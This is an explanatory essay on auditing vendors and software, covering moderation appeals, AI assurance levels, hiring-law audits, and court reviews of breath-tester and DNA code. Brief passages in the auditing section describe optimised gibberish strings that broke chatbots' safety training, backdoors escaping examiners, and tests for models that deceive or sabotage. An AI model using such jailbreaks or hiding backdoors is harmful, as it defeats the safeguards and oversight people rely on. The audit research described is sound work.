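Meta's error rate counts everyone who did not appeal as rightly flagged. Users appealed about 7% of its actions in 2023, and Meta reversed 4.6% of those it reconsidered, about 14 times the rate in the table. The true error rate could be above or below either figure, because people who were rightly flagged may still appeal in hope, and others who were wrongly flagged may not appeal, out of shame or because they think it isn't worth the trouble.

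Reversal rates also vary widely between services. Tumblr's owner, Automattic, approved 42% of user appeals in the EU in the second half of 2025. Google restored 19 accounts after 216 appeals in 2024, or about 9%. The two figures concern different kinds of content, so they don't show that Tumblr's moderators are worse. A low rate can come from accurate first decisions or from appeal reviewers who rarely change their minds. Mark's failed appeals, for example, lower Google's reversal rate and so make Google look more accurate. Google now allows at most two appeals in child-safety cases.

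An outside appeal body at least keeps the vendor from reviewing its own decision. EU law lets users take disputes to certified bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and others. In the year to March 2026, it overturned 59% of the decisions it could examine, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). People bring it the decisions they think are wrong, so the 59% can't be used to estimate how often platforms err overall.

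The centre could examine only 2,907 cases. In another 7,378, the platform did not send the content, and the user won by default. The centre could review fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts. Its decisions do not bind the platforms, and it doesn't take cases about child abuse material. According to RTÉ, its start-up money came from a trust connected with Meta's Oversight Board, though the centre says it is independent of Meta.

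### Workers who talk

Workers made the disclosures about Siri and the glasses, and neither Apple nor Meta had given users a clear picture before then. Workers can report what no file contains, such as what the recordings sound like or what a supervisor said about speed. They are less useful for judging how often something happens, because a grader who hears a couple having sex will remember it and forget the thousands of requests for the weather, and he knows only his own queue. So the contractor's word "regularly" and the figure of under 1% of activations can both be accurate.

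Workers take a risk when they talk about what they do. Less than two months after the Swedish reports, Meta ended its contract with Sama, which said that 1,108 people would lose their jobs. They got six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. Meta said Sama had not met its standards, which Sama rejects. A Kenyan workers' organisation alleges that Meta ended the contract because of the workers' disclosures, according to a BBC report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Dispute Over Fate of Kenyan Workers*. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the correspondence between the two companies.

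The EU's whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of privacy rules, including those who work for contractors and subcontractors, and forbids employers from dismissing them for reporting. It is much less clear how the law could help a worker in Nairobi whose employer has just lost its customer.

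## Auditors with inside access

An auditor might be able to find out why Meta ended its contract with Sama. She could sign a confidentiality agreement, read the two companies' letters, question managers on both sides and publish her conclusion without publishing the letters. She could examine a vendor's server logs or its instructions to reviewers in the same way.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits with inside access for the companies that build the most advanced AI. They argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because many details should stay confidential and others take an expert to interpret. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems.

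Inside access does not guarantee a reliable audit. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. Its auditor had approved the accounts for years. Brundage and colleagues cite Wirecard as a warning about auditors who get most of their income from a few large clients.

### What each kind of access reveals

In January 2024, nearly all known outside audits of leading AI models were black-box tests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compared what auditors could learn from these tests and from inside access.

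| Access | What the auditor works with | What she can find |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Her own questions and the system's answers | Failures that her questions happen to trigger |
| Model weights | The model's internal calculations, and the ability to retrain a copy | Rare failures, hidden abilities, signs of what the model has learned |
| Internal records | Training data, code, documents and the company's own test results | Where a problem came from, and what the company knew about it |

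A black-box test can show that a failure exists, but no practical number of questions can show that there are none. It also tests only the product as a whole. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter stopped the request. The difference matters if someone finds a way around the filter.

An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate how each small change to an input affects the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. Researchers did this with openly available models and found strings of apparent gibberish that also broke the safety training of GPT-4 and Claude 2. A person testing by hand would be unlikely to try such strings. An auditor can also retrain a copy of the model on a few examples to see whether an ability the developer tried to remove comes back.

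Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. An auditor without inside access can only collect and compare conversations, while one with it can test whether the user's politics can be detected in the model's internal calculations. If they can't, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to them. The tools for such tests are still imperfect, and even an examiner who has all the weights can miss a carefully planted backdoor.

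An auditor needs records and interviews to learn who reads users' conversations or how long the vendor keeps them. Records can also expose problems in the training data. Researchers who searched several widely used public datasets found previously overlooked images of child abuse.

While lobbying on the EU's AI law in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than looking at its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make a better case for black-box tests by arguing that they examine the system's actual behaviour, whatever is inside it. They treat such tests as the minimum for any audit. But they go too far in saying the results are guaranteed to match behaviour in practice, since a vendor that recognises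 the auditor can prepare special answers for her.

Vendors worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the vendor's computers without copying the weights, or having them work at the vendor's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants. Remote access still needs work, because an auditor might reconstruct the weights from the results of certain calculations. Auditors may nevertheless be a smaller risk than the vendor's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

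### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much an auditor checked and how much she took on trust. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026, and all but the first depend on investment in new methods.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What could still escape the auditor | Feasible |
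|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, some documents, the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months or longer | Repeats of the company's own tests, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in areas she did not sample, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models and records, continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
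| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several independent teams, checks on hardware, surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that in three weeks she found no sign that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. She would rely on the company's claims for much of the rest. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's safety tests herself and check that the model she examined is the one customers use. She would still assume that the parts she sampled were typical and that nobody was actively deceiving her.

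Even at AAL-3, auditors assume that their monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. A company determined to cheat could feed those tools false data. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out any deception large enough to matter. Auditors at that level would use hardware that reports what it is running, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, arrive at short notice and offer rewards to whistleblowers.

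They would also account for the company's computing power, because training a secret model uses a lot of it. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips and its records account for 97% of their use over three months. The remaining 3% is about 6.5 million chip-hours. In 2024, Meta reported using 7 million chip-hours to train a Llama model with 70 billion weights, so even a small gap in the records could hide a substantial model.

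Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. Either level could catch carelessness, which probably causes many broken promises, but would do little to reassure a user who suspects the vendor of lying.

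### What outside assessors of AI companies have seen

Brundage and colleagues also reviewed how outsiders were assessing leading AI companies up to December 2025. Most assessors had only the access any customer has. Companies chose whether to take part, and the contracts were usually confidential. Some companies did not name their assessors. The assessments focused on what models could do and, increasingly, on whether they tended to deceive people. Few examined how the company made safety decisions. Companies often updated a system without giving assessors access to the new version.

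Some examinations went deeper. British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits, though some of their co-authors work for METR. Several other co-authors work for organisations that assess AI, so they have experience of auditing and a stake in more of it.

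### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please her client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how much this matters in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly environmental audit since 1996, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

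The system had strict rules on paper. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) per audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

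The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
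3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

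Near the end, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants under the old system, so that the researchers could compare the two groups.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

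Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more honestly in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary.) Water pollution accounted for most of the drop, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so these plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group increased the average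 effect, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limit those plants' influence. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the reformed group started receiving it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

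The old system produced false reports even though it already had certificates, penalties and rotation, which people often propose as ways to keep auditors independent. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditing to move away from payment by the client, and have urged progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Back-checks might be easier for software than for smoke, because if the vendor keeps an exact copy of the audited version, a second team can repeat the same test on it months later.

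### Auditors who collude with the vendor

Adding auditors does not help if some of them secretly work for the vendor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* examines this problem for audits of unequal treatment. In its method, organisations such as hospitals or employers each test an AI model on their own confidential cases. They share and add up only totals, such as how many people from each group they asked about and how many the model approved.

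Nobody can check another auditor's totals without seeing the cases behind them. Suppose ten honest auditors each test 100 people from each of two groups, and the model approves 300 of the 1,000 people in one group and 100 of the 1,000 in the other, a gap of 20 percentage points. A colluding auditor reports 200 invented people from the second group, all approved. The second group's approval rate rises to 300 in 1,200, or 25%, and the gap shrinks to 5 points. The false report covers the same number of people as each honest one, and it could have come from an honest organisation that serves only that group.

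The proposed defence splits the audit into rounds and gives each auditor a fixed number of questions per round. An honest auditor keeps drawing from the same set of cases, so her results stay fairly consistent. A colluder who keeps changing her figures to cancel out everyone else's produces inconsistent reports, so the honest auditors give them less weight. In experiments, no moderately or very unfair model passed, even when 49% of the auditors were colluding. Models close to the pass mark were harder to judge, because a small distortion could change the verdict.

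These results assume that the colluders don't coordinate with one another and that the vendor treats the auditors' questions like anyone else's. A vendor that had recruited several auditors would have a strong incentive to coordinate them. A colluder might also escape notice by telling the same lie in every round.

### New York's hiring law

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

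The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, using the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

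Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for these audits on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since some may not have used such a tool and some may have sent the notice by email. An employer can also decide that the law does not apply to it, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit.

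Nearly all the published impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had good reason not to publish them. Fines for breaking the law are at most $547,500 a year under the reading Wright and colleagues use, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. The city kept no central collection, and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

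Many of the audits lacked information about applicants' race or sex. In the example above, suppose another 40 applicants did not give their sex and the tool selected eight of them. If all 40 were women, the true selection rate for women would be 50 in 140, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.71. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a result below 0.8.

For tools that score applicants, the law requires auditors to calculate how many people in each group score above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could reject nearly everyone from one group and still have an excellent ratio at the median. Auditors also had trouble getting data, because the employer hires them but a software company usually runs the tool and holds the information about how it works.

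In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among the same 32 companies, the city had found one possible violation and the comptroller's team found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit. Applicants most need someone else to check in those cases. The city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

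### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors much stronger rights. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the overall opinion is not positive, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The company must publish the report, although it may remove confidential information.

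The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. They included negative opinions on some obligations, so the auditors did not approve everything their clients did. Outsiders can't tell how much the auditors missed, because nobody routinely repeats a random sample of their work. The European Commission's investigations, such as the one into scam ads on Meta's platforms, provide an occasional check.

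The companies choose their auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did. EU law forbids fees that depend on the result and bars auditors who have sold the company certain other services in the previous year. But an auditor can work for the same company for up to ten years in a row, and may still worry about losing the client. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) says that American and European laws are often vague about what "auditing" an AI system involves.

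### Parts of the company the audit leaves out

A client that decides what the auditor examines can choose its best-run product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI company may have many models in use, including internal ones with fewer restrictions than the public version. An accurate report on the public version could then give a false impression of the company.

One proposal is to audit the whole company and let the auditor widen her inquiry when she finds something suspicious. Her report should list what she did not examine and why, and her conclusion should reflect any refusal of access without a good reason. These rules would make a narrow audit easier to recognise, but readers would still have to read past the report's headline. They would also make audits more expensive, and vendors have little reason to accept them in a voluntary system.

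### Reports that go out of date

An update can make an audit report out of date within days. Even if the model stays the same, a new filter setting or a connection to another program can change what the system does. New York's audits are yearly, so a system could change many times between them.

Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that lapse when the vendor makes an important change. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as who approves a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor for smaller changes. There is no agreement yet on which changes are important enough to end a certificate. The monitoring software would also have to run inside the vendor's systems, where a dishonest vendor could interfere with it.

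### The lack of an agreed standard

Financial auditors have detailed accounting rules, but AI auditors have no generally accepted criteria. One auditor may pass a system that another would fail, and a vendor can look for the more lenient one. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations, has published a first standard called AEF-1. It covers matters such as conflicts of interest and auditors' freedom to choose their methods, but does not specify how safe a system has to be.

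A precise standard would create a different problem, because vendors could design their systems to pass it, as Volkswagen did with the emissions test. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to combine fixed criteria with open-ended testing for failures that nobody has listed. Security firms already work this way when a company hires them to break into its network. Results from open-ended testing are harder to compare between vendors, so a ranking based on the fixed criteria alone could reward the company that prepared best for them.

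### Trusting the auditor

Users who can't check a vendor can't check its auditor either. They see a conclusion and perhaps a shortened report, and have to trust that the auditor was competent and honest. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public body that could inspect AI auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Users would then have to trust that body too, but more people would have a chance to catch a false report.

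Back-checks would make users less dependent on any one auditor. After an audit finds no forbidden copies of users' messages, a regulator could send a second team unannounced to search a random sample of the same servers. The second team would need the same access as the first, and a vendor with something to hide would be unlikely to grant it voluntarily.

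## What courts and regulators can make a vendor show

A court can order a vendor to disclose software that it would never disclose by choice. Judges usually do this only when someone's liberty or money depends on what the software reported, so their orders have covered few systems. In New Jersey, drunk-driving cases forced a company to hand over the program inside a breath tester.

### The source code of a breath tester

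Draeger's Alcotest 7110 measures the alcohol in each breath sample twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell. In New Jersey a result of 0.08% is enough to convict a driver. When twenty drivers challenged the machine, Draeger at first refused to show its source code, so the retired judge who heard the evidence had to rely on black-box tests, in which the machine measured samples of known strength. He found it reliable in February 2007.

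Draeger then joined the case, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey sent the matter back so that the drivers could have the code examined. *State v. Chun* (2007) gives the terms. The drivers had to pay for the review and propose an independent software house, and Draeger could object to their choice. The reviewers had 90 days and could consider only whether the software reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath tests. In the end, two independent firms examined the code.

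The worst fault affected people who gave three samples, which happens when the first two disagree too much. Three samples produce six readings, but the program had set aside memory for only four. The machine is supposed to report the lowest acceptable reading. As the Supreme Court of New Jersey explained in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), if the second fuel-cell reading was the lowest, the machine overlooked it and reported the next lowest. These invented readings show how that could convict someone:

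| Sample | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| Second | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| Third | 0.082 | 0.083 |

The first sample is too far from the others to count. The correct result is 0.079, which the machine truncates to 0.07, below the limit. With the fault, the machine uses 0.081 and reports 0.08. The court thought perhaps 5% of people would ordinarily need a third test.

Draeger's own expert identified this fault, and the company's programmer admitted having written it. Both independent firms missed a separate adjustment for aging fuel cells. Fuel cells read low as they age, so the program could raise the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of its gap from the infrared reading. With readings of 0.084 and 0.076, it could add 0.002 to the lower figure. The court learned of this only because the programmer mentioned it near the end of his testimony. Draeger had marketed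 the two measurements as independent, and the judges agreed that the adjustment undercut that claim. They still accepted the adjustment, partly because the machine had measured the known samples accurately.

A defence expert said he had found thousands of programming errors, but the court treated most of his criticisms as matters of style. In March 2008 it ruled the Alcotest reliable on condition that the state recalculate every result based on three samples and have the software corrected.

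Draeger and the state produced a corrected version of the software, but it would have made the state's database of breath tests unusable. The Supreme Court of New Jersey therefore excused the state from installing it in a September 2013 ruling in *State of New Jersey v. Jane H. Chun*. Police kept using the version with the known fault, along with a worksheet to correct its results.

The next serious problem was in the machine's calibration, not its code. In 2018 a judge appointed by the Supreme Court of New Jersey concluded that skipping a thermometer check during calibration undermined the machine's reliability. The omission put more than 20,000 breath tests in doubt.

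### A hidden function in New York's DNA software

Crime laboratories use software to interpret samples that mix DNA from several people. The program calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(the DNA data if the suspect contributed) ÷ P(the DNA data if an unrelated person did instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture than if it is not. It does not mean the odds of guilt are 1,000 to 1, since those odds also depend on the other evidence, and the DNA may be there for an innocent reason. Small samples often lose some of a person's DNA or pick up a stranger's, and the program has to estimate how likely that was.

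New York City's medical examiner wrote its own DNA analysis program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. The office used it in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 to 2017, according to ProPublica, and for years persuaded judges to deny defence lawyers the source code. In July 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ruled that the code was relevant to whether the evidence was admissible. She attached a protective order barring the defence from sharing what it saw, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*.

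Nathan Adams, a systems engineer working for the defence, then read the code and found a function that discarded data in some circumstances. Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* describes the function as contrary to the method the laboratory had set out in testimony and peer-reviewed papers. According to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), the flaw tended to make the software overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

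Caproni lifted the protective order in late 2017, after ProPublica argued that the public had an interest in the code, and ProPublica then published the code. Christopher Flood, a defence lawyer who had sought it for several years, said in ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* that people with an FST report in their case could now learn how wrong it was. By then the laboratory had stopped using the program. Adams had shown that the laboratory's description of its software was wrong, but finding out how much this changed the result in any one case would take a separate calculation.

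### The terms for seeing TrueAllele

After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, TrueAllele, a commercial DNA-analysis program, linked Corey Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. When his lawyers asked for the source code, its maker, Cybergenetics, offered to let their expert read it on the company's computer, under supervision and on camera. He could take only handwritten notes, which he would have to turn in. Any breach would bring an automatic fine of $1,000,000. The company later dropped the demand for his notes but kept most of the other terms.

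Adams, again the defence expert, objected that he could not test the program without running it, or consult a biologist or statistician without email. He also doubted that any expert would accept so much liability.

Mark Perlin, a founder of Cybergenetics, argued that examining the code was unnecessary because more than 30 validation studies had tested the software. He added that the code had about 170,000 lines, which would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. His arithmetic is right, but a reviewer can search for the parts that matter and test them instead of reading every line. The program's length is also a reason not to take it on trust.

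In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey sided with Pickett and held that a defendant can see the code of new DNA software under a protective order if he shows a "particularized need" for it. The trial judge has to consider how specific the request is, whether expert evidence supports it, and how to protect the vendor's property. The court noted that no independent party had checked whether the code of TrueAllele, the software used against Pickett, correctly carried out its published method. Upturn, a group that studies technology and justice, had pointed out that the version used in his case was newer than every validation study.

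Prosecutors said the judges had relied on incorrect information and asked them to reconsider, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). The company behind STRmix, a rival program, also objected. The ruling had said that a review of STRmix uncovered misleading errors, and STRmix (2021) replied that the groups supporting Pickett had told the court some things that were wrong.

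Weeks after the ruling in Pickett, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania (2021) found its reasoning persuasive in another TrueAllele case. The defence teams in the two cases first got a read-only iPad with pen and paper and then, The Markup reported, a copy of the software they could run. The Pickett ruling decided only who could examine TrueAllele's code, and made no finding on whether the code was sound.

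### Whether tests from outside are enough

Another court has since decided that a defendant did not need the source code. Police found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's identity card, and TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion for his DNA. In March 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the use of this evidence in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*. The defence had received the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, and the chance to run TrueAllele on about 27,000 other DNA profiles. Cybergenetics had also run the same data through five programs made by others, which gave similar results. Because the defence could test the method, the judges saw no need for a "fishing expedition" through the source code.

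A defence expert had testified that software averages six errors per thousand lines, which would mean about 1,000 in TrueAllele's 170,000 lines. The court replied that the defence had not tied this average to TrueAllele, although its experts had seen the code in another case. That was a reasonable answer to a general suspicion, but the court was too generous in citing Perlin's estimate that the chance of a false match this strong was about one in 146 trillion. Nobody can measure so low a rate by experiment, so the estimate depends on the same kind of statistical assumptions that the defence wanted to check. The measured false-positive rate was 0.005%, or one in 20,000, and came from a study Perlin had helped to write.

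The Alcotest shows why each side is partly right. Black-box tests on known samples had not exposed a fault that appeared only after a third breath. Two firms that had the code missed the fuel-cell adjustment, while the tests at least showed that the machine stayed accurate despite the adjustment. FST's hidden function also took effect only in some circumstances, and a validation study catches such a function only if it includes samples that trigger it.

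American judges have mostly been satisfied with tests. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) reports that they have admitted TrueAllele evidence over 50 times after a challenge, and that all nine appeal rulings on its reliability favored the company. In March 2025, a New Jersey Superior Court trial judge refused to exclude STRmix evidence in *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro* (2025).

The Supreme Court of New Jersey has also become more cautious about ordering disclosure of source code. In a June 2026 murder case in which police had used facial recognition, it let the defence learn which tools the police had used and how, but held that an order to produce the source code was premature, according to Appellate Law NJ's *The Last Days of June in the Supreme Court* (2026). In *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), the court observed that the defendant "does not yet know whether he needs proprietary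 information". A defendant may struggle to show a particular need for code when he has seen nothing of how the program works.

### Secrecy, cost and the case nobody could afford

Perlin's commercial worry is real. He counted at least ten groups with similar software and said that rivals would pay for his code. But the protective order that Pickett's lawyers proposed excluded anyone with an interest in a competing product and subjected violators to criminal penalties. Companies suing each other over patents routinely exchange source code on such terms. In Pickett's appeal, New Jersey's attorney general opposed disclosure but conceded that it would not harm the prosecution's case.

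Money was a bigger obstacle. When New Jersey replaced the Alcotest 7110 with the 9510, nine drivers challenged the new machine. In May 2023 the state's highest court chose the case of one of them, Colleen Cunningham, for a full inquiry and paused many prosecutions. She asked the state to pay for her experts, arguing that the outcome would affect drivers everywhere and that she was the named party only by chance. The state replied that paying would give it a say in her legal strategy. The court ordered the state to pay for transcripts but not for experts, and the public defender's office found that she did not qualify for help.

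Cunningham withdrew, and in December 2025, after 31 months, the court dismissed the case without deciding whether the Alcotest 9510 was reliable. According to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters* (2025), defendants may still challenge the machine in individual cases, though each would face the same costs with less to gain. Meanwhile, the machine's software needed an update, and Ferketic (2024), in *Interim Guidance on DWI Prosecutions with Alcotest 9510 Instruments Pending Firmware Updates*, told police how to handle its results until the update arrived.

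### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In New Jersey, the state had to prove that its breath tester was reliable. The law in England and Wales presumed that computers worked, and hundreds of people who ran post offices there were convicted largely on data from a single computer system.

Fujitsu supplied the Horizon accounting system to Post Office branches from 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, had to make up shortfalls in their accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted them itself for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon, about 700 of them after prosecutions by the Post Office.

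Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, had called this impractical in 1997. It thought most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering wrong data. Parliament repealed the rule, and courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. Fujitsu held most of the evidence of faults in Horizon.

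Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for more of Horizon's records, but judges refused to halt the case. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

Under such a rule, courts can convict innocent people even when a system is accurate nearly all the time. Suppose a fault creates a false shortfall in the accounts of one in 10,000 branches each month. With 12,000 branches, that makes about 14 false shortfalls a year, or more than 200 over 15 years. Prosecutors look only at branches with shortfalls, so the rare errors are concentrated in the cases that reach court. Horizon's accuracy on millions of ordinary transactions was therefore little evidence that it was accurate in those cases.

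The defects in Horizon came out in a civil case that 555 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, brought against the Post Office with money from litigation funders. The court obtained Fujitsu's records of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over, and experts for both sides studied thousands of entries. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that the early version of Horizon was not at all robust.

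The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, of which about £46 million went on legal costs and funding. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

Reform of the presumption has been much slower. In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose known bugs, audits and security records. The Ministry of Justice did not call for evidence on changing the law until January 2025. The call closed that April, and by the end of the year Parliament had not replaced the presumption.

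The ministry worried that a stricter rule could let defendants delay routine cases, and suggested exempting evidence such as text messages and breathalyser readings. The concern about delay is fair, but breath testers can have serious bugs too, as the Alcotest did. Disclosing a system's error log would be much less burdensome than a full code review, and Horizon's log contained much of what the defendants needed.

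### A right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people subject to certain automated decisions demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" without first going to court. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet gave her some information, which suggested that her credit was good, but withheld more as a trade secret.

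In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that CK was entitled to know which of her personal data the company had used and how it had used them to reach the result. The explanation has to be understandable, so a complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The company could, for example, show how different data about her would have changed the outcome.

A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judges also held that a country can't have a general rule, as Austria did, that trade secrets override the right to an explanation.

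An explanation is still a statement by the vendor. CK could compare it with her own records and notice if it contradicted the decision, but she could not tell whether the software worked that way. A regulator with the underlying data and code could check this. The right also covers only decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it would not help someone whose text message a filter had wrongly marked as spam.

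### Liability for defective software

From 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive will go further for people harmed by a product. It expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or on the vendor's servers, but exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that an update introduced, or for failing to supply a security update.

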